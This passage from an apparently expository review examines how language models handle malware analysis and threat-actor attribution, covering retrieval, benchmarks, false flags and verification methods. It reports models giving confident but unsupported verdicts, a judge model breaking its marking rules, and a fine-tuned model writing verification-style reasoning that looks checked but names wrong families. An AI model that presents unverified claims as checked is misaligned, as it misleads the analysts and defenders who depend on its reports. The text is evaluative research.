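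Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a small model trained on security texts, gave these scores but was an unreliable judge. It made mistakes adding up its own marks, so the researchers recalculated the totals with a program. Three plans received zero only because the judge's reply had the wrong format. The 16 in the table is the score a nearly empty plan gets under the marking rules after global search fails.

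The judge also broke the marking rules. Kabra and colleagues report that if attackers changed every address, domain and hash, all the searches in both GraphRAG plans would still work, but only 4 of the 14 (29%) in the plain-retrieval plan would. When fewer than 30% of searches would still work, the rules allow at most 3 points out of 10 on each of two criteria, but the judge gave the plain-retrieval plan 8 and 9. With the limits applied, that plan's total would have been 67 instead of 78, and GraphRAG would have had a clear lead on this report.

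The stricter prompt also raises scores partly because it asks for what the marking scheme rewards, which is ready-made searches, notes on false alarms and durable clues. A higher score therefore shows that the model followed instructions, which is useful, but shows little about how many claims were true. Only one of the ten criteria concerns invented indicators and labels, and the judge gave all three plans full marks for it under the stricter prompt. The rule that an indicator must appear word for word in the source is still a good one, because a simple text comparison can enforce it without a judge.

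### What retrieval cannot fix

When nobody has written the relevant report, the safe response is to decline, but retrieval products differ greatly in how often they do so. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial products on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, using a collection with one document per question. Retrieval cut wrong answers from about 56% to between 2% and 3%, but the collection did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions. Over three rounds, CustomGPT.ai's product answered these 17% of the time, OpenAI's 22% and Google's 98%, although the prompts for the last two included instructions to decline. The researchers disclose that they work for CustomGPT.ai, and 18 questions are too few to distinguish between the two lower rates.

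Google's product was right 33 of the 53 times it answered such questions, because its model had learned the facts in training. It would have no such facts about a new malware sample. An empty search result also doesn't show whether the file is dangerous, since reports on a new campaign may take weeks to appear.

Retrieval passes on mistakes in the documents. If an analyst had published the incorrect server path that radare2 gave for SysJoker, a model could quote the report accurately and still send defenders looking for the wrong path. A similar problem arises when a company withdraws a conclusion but the collection keeps the original report. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* points out that a model may state a false claim more confidently when a misleading passage looks authoritative.

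More sources do not always mean more evidence. If three companies repeat the wrong SysJoker path from the same original report, a model will find three citations for one mistake. Cheng, Fu and colleagues link reports in their database that mention the same malware or group, even under different names, but do not determine whether those reports were written independently. They also warn that a model can treat advice as observation. If one report describes a behaviour its analysts saw and another only recommends watching for it, a careless summary will count two sightings.

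A retrieved passage can be accurate but describe a different program. Suppose a vendor report from last year correctly identifies 203.0.113.45 as a control server for a certain infostealer. The file updchk.exe contains the same address, so the search ranks that report first. The model then reports that updchk.exe belongs to the infostealer's family and steals browser passwords, citing a reliable company. But the hosting provider may have since given the address to a new customer. Even if the same criminals still use it, they may run several kinds of malware from one server. The report supports only the claim that the address served as a control server last year.

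## Naming the malware family and the actor behind it

An analyst can read a few lines of updchk.exe's code and confirm that the program starts itself at login. To name its family or the group that runs it, the analyst must also know that other families or groups do not share its features. That knowledge is never complete, and a new report can overturn it.

*From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) measured how often a feature is unique to one group, using ATT&CK and Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware families and the groups that use them. In ATT&CK, which covers 152 groups, 73% used at least one program that no other listed group used. In Malpedia, which covers 800, only 24% did, partly because few reports exist on the lesser-known groups. Only 34% of ATT&CK groups used a technique that no other group used. When techniques, software and exploited flaws from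 both catalogues were combined, 64% of groups still had no unique feature. The Run key technique in updchk.exe, T1547.001, appears in the profiles of 50 groups.

### From a sample to the people behind it

To get from a file to the people responsible, an analyst has to establish several claims, each with its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| This sample belongs to this family | Distinctive code or configuration shared with verified samples | Leaked source code, shared libraries, planted features |
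| This group used this family here | Servers, methods or victims that connect this attack to the group, and a search for other users of the malware | Tools sold to many buyers or passed between groups |
| These people are the group | Account records, payments, intercepted messages or human sources | Stolen identities, hired contractors, groups that split or merge |

Leaked code makes it harder to identify the actor from the malware family. The source code of Mirai, which takes over routers and cameras, has been public since 2016, and many criminals have built their own versions. A match with Mirai's code therefore shows where the code came from but not who is using it. Criminals also sell finished tools. Saha and colleagues give the example of PoisonIvy, a remote access trojan that several groups obtained on underground markets.

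Analysts sometimes discover only later that several groups share the same malware. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025) describes how researchers first attributed all attacks with the Winnti trojan to one "Winnti Group", but later found that several groups were using it. A model trained on the early reports could still name the Winnti Group whenever it recognises the trojan.

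Uncertainty accumulates along the chain. If the only route to the people runs through the family and the group, then

P(all three claims) = P(family) × P(group | family) × P(people | family and group)

Suppose an analyst is 90% sure of the family, 50% sure that a particular group used it, because other groups use the same malware, and 80% sure who belongs to that group. The chance that all three judgments are right is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36%. Evidence that doesn't depend on the family, such as a server the group rented under a known account, can raise that figure, but a model that is given only the sample doesn't have such evidence.

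Attackers can also imitate one another's methods. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) argues from simulated attacks that AI agents make this easier.

### A planted clue in Olympic Destroyer

*A Modular Approach to Automatic Cyber Threat Attribution using Opinion Pools* (2024) defines a false flag as a clue that attackers leave to avoid blame or shift it to someone else. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disabled computers at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, around the time of the opening ceremony. Security researchers soon publicly linked the malware to North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups.

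The security company Kaspersky concluded that the attackers behind Olympic Destroyer had copied a Rich header from an earlier program by Lazarus, a North Korean group, to implicate that group. The Rich header is a hidden record that Microsoft's build tools leave in a program, listing the tools used to make it. Kaspersky found that the header in one Olympic Destroyer component was identical to the one in the Lazarus program. This looked like strong evidence against Lazarus, but the header listed a much older compiler than the one that had produced the component's code. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence agency over a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer.

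Grounding in tool output would not have prevented this mistake. A tool would have reported the header correctly, and a model's claim that it matches a Lazarus sample would have been true and supported. The mistake was to conclude from the match that Lazarus wrote the program. Kaspersky exposed the forgery by comparing the header with the rest of the file. A model with a disassembler could make the same comparison, but it would not expose a more careful forger who left no contradiction between the two.

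### Many names for one thing

Antivirus companies have never agreed on names for malware, although researchers proposed a common scheme in the early 1990s. Suppose four scanners give updchk.exe the invented labels `Trojan.Win32.Brackwater.ab`, `Backdoor/Brackwtr.C`, `Stealer.Lumepik` and `Generic.7741`. AVClass, a tool from 2016, removes general words such as "Trojan", merges known aliases and picks the name that the most scanners gave. If its alias list maps "Brackwtr" to "Brackwater", it picks Brackwater, with two votes. A newer tool, ClarAVy, combines the labels with a statistical model. Neither tool examines the program's code. Some antivirus products license the same scanning engine, so two votes may come from one source.

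Names for groups are even less stable. Cheng and colleagues point out that one Russian group is called APT29, Cozy Bear or Nobelium, depending on the company. In June 2025, Microsoft and CrowdStrike announced a shared mapping between their group names, but each company kept its own.

Roa and colleagues combined the alias lists of many such sources, collecting 3,287 group names and linking any two that a source listed as aliases. This produced 977 clusters, of which 62% had only one name and 2% had 15 or more. Groups that more companies reported on tended to have more names (a correlation of 0.88).

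Merging the aliases of a threat group recovers information scattered across its names. Malpedia linked one set of four names to six malware families, while the full cluster containing those names was linked to 321 families. But a single bad alias can merge different groups. The US government used "Grizzly Steppe" for an operation by two Russian groups, APT28 and APT29. One source listed it as another name for APT29, which put both groups in the same cluster. In the largest cluster, a single link connected 114 names around Lazarus, a North Korean group, to 400 others, many of them for Chinese groups. A retrieval system that followed every alias would attribute Chinese malware to North Korea.

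Roa and colleagues doubt that a common standard would solve this. An attack leaves traces only on certain computers at a certain time, and each company sees only its own customers' data, whereas astronomers can all observe the same star. Two companies may therefore draw the boundaries of a group differently, so their names do not match one to one.

### Tests of family identification

Bai, Jelodar and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Malware Family Classification using Weighted Hierarchical Ensembles of Large Language Models*, gave four models the source code and imported functions of 200 Windows malware samples and had them choose one of ten labels for each sample. The paper calls the labels families, but they are types of malware, such as worm, ransomware and downloader, so a correct answer of "ransomware" does not identify the specific ransomware family.

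The researchers then combined the three better models, weighting each model's vote by its performance. If no label won more than half the weight, the system pooled votes for related labels, such as dropper and downloader, and chose the strongest label within the winning group. Macro-F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for each type, so rare types count as much as common ones.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
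|---|---|---|
| CodeLLaMA 7B | 42.0% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.5% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.5% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.0% | 0.40 |
| Simple majority vote | 74.0% | 0.48 |
| Weighted vote with groups | 75.0% | 0.48 |

The accuracy figures look better than they are. The scoring treated "Trojan" and "Backdoor" as the same answer, and 126 of the 200 samples had one of these labels. A program that always answered "Trojan" would have scored 63%, just below GPT-5.1. The weighted vote beat the simple one by only two samples, and the researchers set the weights on the same 200 samples they used for scoring.

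The effect of the prompt's wording is also unclear. Bai and colleagues write that five other wordings typically changed the results by less than 3 to 5 percentage points, but their table lists GPT-4.1's accuracy as only 14% to 17% with those wordings.

Recalling published reports probably helped little in this test, because experts labelled the samples for the study and the task was not to name a family. The prompt offered no "unknown" option. It also prohibited explanations, so a reader could not tell what evidence a model's label was based on.

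*MARS* (2026) used named families, with labels from the public repository MalwareBazaar. The researchers collected language models' claims about 285 Windows and 260 Linux samples and removed all family names. They then trained an ordinary classifier to predict the family from the remaining text, keeping near-identical samples together in either the training or the test data. This design prevents the classifier from relying on a family name that a language model had copied or reproduced from a report.

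Always choosing the most common family would be right for 10.5% of the Windows samples and 15.4% of the Linux samples. A classifier given only the models' verdicts did about as well or worse. The models' detailed claims contained more information about the family than the verdicts did, but the study did not show that they contained more than the tool output behind them, so a model's summary is not a proven substitute for the original evidence when identifying a family. The language models were not asked to name the family themselves, and nobody had independently checked the MalwareBazaar labels.

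### Tests of actor attribution

The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) uses "attack attribution" to mean linking evidence to an actor, a campaign or a technique, and includes a system that reports on malware families. A published score for "attribution" may therefore measure something other than identifying the actor.

*CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) included an early test of actor attribution. Models read a threat report without the group's name and had to name the group from memory. An answer counted as correct if it gave the group's name or an alias, and as plausible if it gave a related group.

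Its successor, *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025), used 100 reports. GPT-5 rewrote each as a list of facts, replaced the group's name with "they" and left out sentences that named other groups. People then checked the lists for remaining clues to the group's identity. Models also had to identify an ATT&CK technique from a description of an attack, and to recommend defences. The table shows GPT-5's scores in per cent (F1 for defences, accuracy for the other tasks).

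| Task | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the technique | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| Recommend defences | 32.6 | 51.9 |
| Name the actor | 39.0 | 63.0 |

GPT-5 was far better at identifying the technique than the actor. GPT-4o named the right actor in 35% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 31%. Gemini matched GPT-5 on techniques, so skill at recognising techniques does not carry over to naming actors.

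A model can answer much of this test by recall, because the lists kept the names of malware and even the attackers' web addresses. In one example, the text includes the malware names VOLDEMORT, DUSTTRAP and TOUGHPROGRESS, and the answer is APT41. A model that remembers who uses TOUGHPROGRESS does not have to reason about behaviour. A model with web search can look up the original report, which probably explains much of the 24-point gain from searching. Each question had one correct answer, and the paper describes no rule for aliases, so some "wrong" answers may have been other names for the right group.

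*AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) tried to limit the models' recall of answers from training data by testing on 30 reports published after their training ended. GPT-4o extracted the techniques, indicators, malware names, tools and dates from each report. The system then searched 2,199 older reports for similar cases, with web search switched off, and a model named the two most likely groups and the countries behind them. The table shows how often the right answer was ranked first and how often it was among the two.

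| Model | Group, first choice | Group, either choice | Country, first choice | Country, either choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 73% | 87% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 67% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o's 63% is 19 correct answers out of 30 reports, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 78%. Rani and Shukla also counted an attribution as correct if it appeared in any of three attempts, which may overstate the accuracy for an analyst who asks only once. Using new reports does not fully rule out recall either. One report described a campaign that used Crimson RAT, malware that researchers had long associated with the group APT36, and the system cited that association in its answer.

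The system mistakenly chose APT29 for a report on APT28, citing phishing, stolen accounts and ordinary web protocols. Saha and colleagues found phishing attachments in the profiles of 72 groups and web protocols in those of 47, so the explanation would fit many groups. A test that accepted every alias in the merged Grizzly Steppe cluster would have marked this answer correct.

A fluent explanation can hide such weak evidence. GPT-4o gave the system's explanations an average of 8.9 out of 10 for fluency and 8.6 for how informative they were, but it did not check whether the evidence singled out the group. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes a benchmark that tests models on spotting false flags. However, it scores how well they weigh evidence by how closely their wording matches a reference answer, so a model could score well despite poor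 reasoning.

In *CyLens* (2025), two small models built for threat intelligence named the right actor in 80% and 84% of cases, compared with 40% for GPT-4o. But the paper also treats Mirai as an actor, and criticises OpenAI's o1 for attributing one attack to an "outside attacker" instead of "Mirai". Anyone can use Mirai's code, so o1's vaguer answer was arguably better supported.

Hussain and Petrova (2026), in *Threat Actor Attribution Applying a Tactics–Techniques–Procedures Approach*, reached 93% with conventional classifiers, using a language model only to extract the techniques. Adding the victim's location and industry improved the results. This suggests that a combination of common features can be distinctive even if no single one is, which Saha and colleagues' count of unique features would not capture. But the techniques came from ATT&CK, which records analysts' existing attributions.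 A classifier can learn to reproduce those attributions whether or not they are right, and its success in doing so does not show that it would recognise a group that has changed its methods.

The language models in these actor tests date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones will probably score higher, especially with web search, but better recall would not help them identify an actor who bought a copy of a tool last month.

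### An answer that leaves the actor open

AthenaBench required a group's name on the last line of every answer, so a model earned no credit for answering that the evidence was insufficient. *APTInvestBench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated investigations, handles uncertainty better in its labels. It preserves one source report's tentative link to the group Patchwork, and three of its cases have labels, such as Purple Fox and Zardoor, that name malware or an unresolved attribution.

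Suppose an analyst compares updchk.exe with verified samples of the invented Brackwater family and finds the same unusual routine for decoding text. A properly limited report could read:

| Question | Answer | Confidence and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does it share code with Brackwater? | Yes, the decoding routine at 0x401300 matches three verified samples | High: the code is there to compare, and a search of unrelated programs found no match |
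| Does it belong to the Brackwater family? | Probably | Moderate: the configuration format differs, and someone may have reused the routine |
| Who runs it? | Not determined | At least two groups have used Brackwater, and nothing connects this file to either |

A responder can use this report to search the network for other Brackwater traces, and will not have to undo anything if the actor turns out to be a third group. The report should also list evidence that would change its conclusion, such as a matching configuration format or records of who rented the server at 203.0.113.45.

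Naming only a country is still risky. The models in Rani and Shukla's test got the country right more often than the group, but their guesses relied partly on who the victims were, and attackers with different sponsors can choose the same victims. In the Olympic Destroyer case, the forged header pointed to the wrong country as well as the wrong group.

Security companies can track attacks without naming the actor. Mandiant gives a new set of related attacks a temporary name and can connect it to an established group later, as it did when it merged UNC2452 into APT29. A model can likewise describe the activity under a neutral label until someone finds evidence of who was behind it.

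## Checking claims before they are reported

A model can write a report on updchk.exe that presents supported and unsupported claims in the same confident wording. A verification step tests each claim before a responder acts on it. How much protection this gives depends on what is checked and who or what checks it.

### Four questions about a claim

A check can ask four things about an identifier such as an address or a technique number:

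1. Is it well formed?
2. Does it exist in a catalogue or other record?
3. Does it occur in this sample? For a technique number, the question is whether the behaviour occurs.
4. Does it support the sentence that cites it?

Suppose a model has the strings, imports and decompiled code of updchk.exe and drafts the five sentences below. A dash means the sentence has already failed.

| Sentence in the draft | Well formed? | Exists? | In the sample? | Supports the sentence? |
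|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It contains the address 203.0.113.450." | No, each part must be 255 or less | – | – | – |
| "It captures input (T1056.099)." | Yes | No such entry in ATT&CK | – | – |
| "It schedules a task to run at login (T1053.005)." | Yes | Yes | Not found | – |
| "It records keystrokes, because it imports `GetAsyncKeyState`." | Yes | Yes, a real Windows function | Yes | No, games import it too |
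| "If it detects no debugger, it writes its own path under the Run key (T1547.001, call at 0x40124A)." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last sentence can go into the report unchanged. The first needs a corrected address, and the fourth could say that the program can test whether a key is down.

A program can check an identifier's format by comparing it with a pattern, but an invented hash in the right format will pass. Looking up whether the identifier exists works well for ATT&CK and CVE numbers, because official bodies assign them and publish the lists. It works poorly for hashes, because a hash that appears in no database may belong to a new file. If the file is available, a program can compute its hash and compare it with the reported one.

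The third question is hard to answer because a search can match something that is not in the sample or miss something that is. G DATA's *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026), an account of one analyst's trial, has an example of each from the same Office document. The document exploited a flaw in Equation Editor, an old Office component, to download more malware. GPT-5.1-mini classified the document as clean because it contained no macros, but reported decalage.info as a very suspicious domain. That domain is the website of oletools, the software the model was using to read the document, and oletools prints the address in its output. GPT-5.1 later made the same mistake. The domain is well formed and exists, and a search of the tool output would find it, so a check has to search the document itself to reject it.

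Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched all the extracted files for web addresses and found none, because the malicious code assembles the download address while running. It found the address after the analyst told it to use an emulator, which runs code on a simulated processor. A check that deleted every address missing from the file's strings would have removed this true and useful indicator.

A program can check whether the evidence establishes a claim only when the claim is simple, such as "the file contains the address 203.0.113.45". For most other claims, a person or a model has to judge.

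### When a model checks its own answer

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check itself in four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the draft in the light of the answers.

In an example from "Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models", a model drafts a list of politicians born in New York that includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. It then generates a question about where each person was born, answers Chicago for Clinton and Boston for Bloomberg, and removes both names. The method relies on a model answering one narrow question more accurately than it writes a long list.

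The researchers tried several versions of the third step. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft still in the prompt. The model tends to repeat the draft's errors, because language models often copy text already in the prompt. The two-step version puts the questions in a new prompt without the draft. The factored version gives each question its own prompt, so the answers cannot influence one another either. Another version adds an explicit step to compare each answer with the draft.

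The table shows results for 56 questions that ask for people with a given profession who were born in a given city. All four rows show results from Llama 65B, a model from 2023.

| Method | Correct names per answer | Wrong names per answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

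The two-step version cut the number of wrong names by 77%, but it also cut correct ones by 36%. Nearly two thirds of the remaining names were still wrong. Checking does not always reduce the number of correct answers. On 418 questions with several short answers each, the factored version raised precision from 40% to 50% and recall from 38% to 46%.

Dhuliawala and colleagues gave the model no documents or tools, so it could check its answers only against its own memory. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that, without external data, this method may confirm wrong answers in specialised fields such as engineering.

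When a model checks its malware claims in a new prompt that hides its draft, it can't copy errors from the draft, but it can still make them again. Some errors are easier to catch this way than others. Suppose a model without access to the file invents a hash for updchk.exe. Asked for the hash again in a new prompt, it will probably invent a different one, and the mismatch shows that it was guessing. But if the model treats importing `GetAsyncKeyState` as proof of keylogging, it will give the same wrong answer in every prompt.

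### Four kinds of checker

| Checker | What it can settle | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A program | Format, catalogue entries, hashes, exact quotations | Whether the evidence supports the sentence |
| A second model | Whether code or a passage appears to support a claim | Errors that both models make |
| Re-execution (running a script or the sample) | Whether a script decodes the data, or the sample acts as predicted | Actions the run does not trigger, and their purpose |
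| A person | Support, importance and the final verdict | Errors that need more time than the person has |

A second model is the most flexible of these checks and the hardest to rely on. Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* that models prone to inventing facts may still be good at checking them. They also examine how much this checking depends on high-quality evidence, and find weaknesses in its robustness. A reviewing model should therefore receive the code or passage behind a claim. If it receives only the first model's summary, it can judge whether the claim sounds plausible but not whether it is supported. SentinelOne's agents meet this condition because each reviews the others' findings using output from its own tool, and Malaika has a separate agent to review the evidence.

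### Labels and a quality score in LCC-LLM

LCC-LLM, the Windows malware system that Pedraza Pohlenz and colleagues published in May 2026, combines tool output, retrieval and automatic checks. When an analyst submits a file with a question, the system identifies the file type from its first bytes and runs the matching static analysis tools. It then searches several collections of security knowledge by keyword and vector, and merges and re-ranks the results. It adds evidence from the sample, including decompiled code, suspicious imports and matches from capa, a tool that recognises common program capabilities. A specialist agent or a fine-tuned model then drafts an answer.

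A program first extracts identifiers from the draft, including technique numbers, CVEs, IP addresses, hashes, web addresses and ports. It labels each one verified, valid-but-unverified or invalid. In the draft on updchk.exe, it should label T1056.099 invalid.

The labels may overstate how thoroughly a claim has been checked. In the published algorithm, the function that validates an identifier receives only the identifier, without the sample or the retrieved passages. If the software works the same way, it can check whether an identifier is well formed and exists, but not whether it occurs in the sample or supports the sentence. The list of items to extract also omits malware family and group names, so an unsupported family name gets no label.

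Next, the system scores the whole answer on five measures: information density, completeness of structure, lack of repetition, sensible length, and agreement with the evidence. The total is a weighted sum,

σ = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄ + w₅d₅

If σ reaches an upper threshold, the system accepts the answer. If σ falls between the upper and lower thresholds, the model uses feedback on the first answer to write a new one. If σ is below the lower threshold, the system discards the answer, fills in a template from the tool output and retrieved passages, and attaches the verified evidence.

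Only one of the five measures concerns evidence. If the weights were equal and added up to 1, a well-written answer that contradicted all the evidence could still score 0.8. A safer design would reject such an answer whatever its style. The published algorithm also has no step that removes identifiers labelled invalid. Nor does it extract and label the identifiers in a rewritten answer, although rewriting could introduce new ones.

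### A perfect pass rate with no correct families

Pedraza Pohlenz and colleagues report that all ten of LCC-LLM's analyses of real samples passed, and that text similarity to reference answers averaged 0.634 across 43 types of task. But the model did not name any malware family correctly.

| Measure | Result | What the test covered |
|---|---|---|
| Structured analysis pass rate | 10 out of 10 | The whole pipeline |
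| Average text similarity, 43 task types | 0.634 | Apparently the fine-tuned model alone |
| Family identification: similarity | 0.655 | Apparently the fine-tuned model alone |
| Family identification: exact matches | 0% | Apparently the fine-tuned model alone |
| Technique mapping: similarity | 0.761 | Apparently the fine-tuned model alone |
| Technique mapping: F1 | 0.426 | Apparently the fine-tuned model alone |

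One reason both results can be true is that the tests covered different systems. The researchers ran the 43 tasks on the trained model with standard text-generation software, and they attribute the errors to the model's training. The scores therefore appear to exclude retrieval, labels and the quality score. The pass rate appears only in the paper's abstract, which credits it to the grounded pipeline.

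The measures also reward different things. For text similarity, a second model turns the answer and the reference into vectors a and b, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two malware reports with the same headings, vocabulary and general findings will have similar vectors even if they name different families. The model had learned what such a report looks like much better than the facts it should contain. In the family task, it usually wrote the word "classification" where the family name belonged. In technique mapping, 53% of the technique numbers it gave were correct, and it found 36% of those in the reference answers.

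The pass rate probably measures form as well. The paper gives no criteria for passing, but its abstract says the pipeline produced graphs of the program's structure, technique mappings, advice on detection and finished reports. The pipeline could produce all of these and still name the wrong malware family. Ten samples are also very few. Even though all ten passed, the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate runs from about 69% to 100%.

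The model's raw answers include examples of both problems. The model classified one file as "AgentTesla (Downloader)", although AgentTesla is an infostealer and the model had noted that the code used no network functions. Another file resembled updchk.exe, with keylogger imports, contact with a control server and a Run key entry. The model gave its family as "Keylogger", which is a type of malware, not a family. It also treated T1547 as doubtful, although adding a Run key entry is a sub-technique of T1547.

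These answers look as if somebody has checked them because the training data included examples of step-by-step reasoning and verification, and the model learned to write in that style. In the second case, it reasoned for several paragraphs before giving the wrong malware family. The long preambles also used up the space for the answer, so several reports broke off.

The paper does not compare the pipeline's claims with the checks on and off, scored against the correct families and techniques, so these figures do not measure how much the checks help.

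### Signals from inside the model

Another approach is to look for signs of uncertainty while the model generates its answer. The security company CyCraft proposed this for reverse engineering in a Black Hat talk, *Pay Attention to the Clue* (2025). According to the abstract, the company's system first collects clues from the decompiled code, such as Windows functions and the constants that identify known algorithms. It then uses entropy and attention tracking to check that the model's answer rests on those clues.

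Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible continuations:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy is 2 bits if a model gives four family names a probability of 25% each, and 0.24 bits if it gives one name 97% and the other three 1% each. Attention tracking estimates which parts of the prompt the model used, so it could flag a family name that the model produced without using any of the clues in the prompt.

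The abstract states that the framework significantly improves accuracy but gives no figures. Low entropy also doesn't reliably indicate that a claim is true. As Pedraza Pohlenz and colleagues fine-tuned their model, its average output entropy fell from 0.945 to 0.154. They took this as a sign of growing confidence, but the fine-tuned model identified no families correctly. Attention tracking has a similar limit, because a model can draw on the right clue and misinterpret it. For example, the keystroke claim in the draft on updchk.exe does come from the import it cites.

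### Five passes over the same report

G DATA's trial tested repeated checking under more realistic conditions. The analyst, who had 11 years of experience, set up two virtual machines. One ran the models and static analysis tools, and the other was an isolated Windows system for running malware. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced results of similar quality in early tests. The analyst then continued with Sonnet and the larger Claude Opus.

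The model had to check the critical details in each report, including addresses, hashes, file names, registry keys and line numbers. In each pass it went back to the sample, looked for the key information again and added corrections to the report. The analyst used samples from their own earlier reports, so errors were easy to recognise.

After five passes, the reports still contained frequent mistakes about indicators, the relationships between files, and where the malware had installed itself. G DATA gives no counts, so the error rate is unknown, but the result suggests that the passes were not independent. If each pass had a 50% chance of catching any remaining mistake, five passes would leave 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of the original mistakes. Later passes probably missed the same mistakes as earlier ones, or the corrections introduced new errors.

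The models did even worse at verdicts, misjudging how important their findings were and drawing conclusions too hastily. When they had results from VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus scanners, they relied mainly on those. This is a particular problem for G DATA's analysts, who mostly receive files on which the scanners have failed. Telling the models to ignore the scanners helped only partly.

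The models were still useful. In a program with about ten thousand files, one model found a leftover path, containing a project name, that the analyst had missed a year earlier. An analyst can confirm that path in a moment by opening the file, while checking a verdict on the whole program could take hours.

### Running the result

The trial's clearest success was in writing scripts. The analyst had taken about six hours to work out and decrypt one sample. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.6 each wrote a working decryption script for it in 30 minutes. The comparison slightly favours the models, because only the analyst's script also worked on similar samples. The analyst estimated that checking and generalising a model's script might take another hour.

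A script is easier to check than a report because it either works or fails, and the model can use the error to try again. If an unpacking script extracts a working program from the sample, it also confirms the model's claims about where the malware stores the hidden program, which algorithm protects it, and how the two files are related.

The output can still mislead. G DATA warns that a script could print an invented server address instead of extracting one. Reading the script should reveal this, as should running it on a second sample that uses a different server. The output can also hide a failure, as when GPT-5 converted unreadable XLoader text to Base64.

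Re-execution also works for claims about behaviour. To test the Run key claim about updchk.exe, an analyst can run the program in an isolated virtual machine without a debugger and look for a new value called "UpdChk". Finding the value confirms the claim for that run, but not finding it does not refute the claim, because the program may have detected the virtual machine or quit for another reason.

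### People as checkers

A person can weigh evidence that no program can, but a model's suggestions influence the person who checks them. Basque, Doria and colleagues measured this influence in *Decompiling the Synergy*, a study presented at a security conference in February 2026. They recruited 24 novices, who averaged two years of reverse-engineering experience, and 24 experts, who averaged six.

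Each participant analysed two programs written for the study, a server and an encrypted file manager, and explained how to obtain a secret stored in each. They used IDA Pro for both. For one program, chosen at random, they could also ask a language model to summarise functions, suggest names, look for security flaws or answer questions. The study ran in 2024 and 2025, with GPT-4o as the default model. Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8. The understanding rate was this score divided by the time taken, in points per minute.

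With model help, the novices' average rate rose by about 98%, from 0.04 to 0.07, and no longer differed significantly from the experts' rate. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives the novices' rate without help as 0.06. The experts' rate did not change significantly. With help, the experts spent less than half as long on four functions that used standard algorithms, such as Base64 decoding, but more than three times as long on two custom functions.

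Participants misunderstood some part of the program in 20 of the 96 explanations, 10 with model help and 10 without, but the kinds of error differed. Three participants described a buffer overflow (a flaw that lets a program write past the end of its memory space) where none existed. All three had asked the model to look for flaws, and it had suggested an overflow in a different function for each of them. They spent more than three times as long as average on those functions.

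Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. Participants who used the flaw-finding feature tended to understand less, but those who were already struggling may have been more likely to try it. Participants could not run the program or use a debugger, which made false suggestions harder to reject. But the programs were small and not obfuscated, so a false lead in real malware could take longer to disprove.

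The study also suggests that approving a model's output is a weak check. Participants who named more functions and variables themselves tended to understand the program better, but those who got more names from the model did not. Basque and colleagues think that choosing a name forces analysts to commit to an idea of what the code does, though understanding may also come first and make naming easier. One of the most useful combinations was a summary from the model followed by a name from the participant. The ten participants with the highest understanding rates asked 1.7 questions per function, compared with 3.4 for the ten with the lowest.

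A report is easier to review if it explains how to test each claim. G DATA's analyst had the models list every step needed to verify their findings. For updchk.exe, the steps could be to open the function at 0x401200, confirm that `path` holds the program's own location, and check which key the call at 0x40124A writes to. A reviewer who follows them examines the code directly and can reject the claim without reconstructing how the model arrived at it.

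## How far grounding has been shown to reduce errors

When a grounded system makes fewer false claims than an ungrounded one, the difference may come from the grounding, a better model, easier samples, or fewer claims overall.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test runs the same model with and without grounding, but the ungrounded version can be set up in several ways. Comparing a model that has a new file with one that does not would show a large but uninformative gain. Researchers more often run an ablation, in which they remove one part of a system, such as retrieval, and keep the rest. This measures what that part adds to the others, not the total effect of grounding.

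The researchers also need to know the right answers for each sample. If they check claims against a list for the whole malware family, they may mark a true claim as false, as happened with GolfSpy.

Studies of grounding should report recall as well as precision, because a system that reports nothing makes no false claims. Suppose a sample uses ten techniques. A system that reports only two of them, both correctly, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%. Another system reports 12 techniques, 8 of them correct, for a precision of 67% and a recall of 80%. Precision alone would rank the first system higher, even though it missed eight of the ten techniques.

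Correct answers can also come from memory. To check for this in their reverse-engineering puzzles, Benkraouda and colleagues gave models only a puzzle's description and asked for the secret text. The models reproduced some answers from the picoCTF collection but hardly any from NYU-CTF. When the researchers renamed or reworded puzzles and ran the agents again, the agents still solved most of the ones they had solved before, so the models were analysing the puzzles as well as remembering answers. A similar check for malware would give a model only the family's name and count how many of the listed techniques it gets right.

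### How Malaika works

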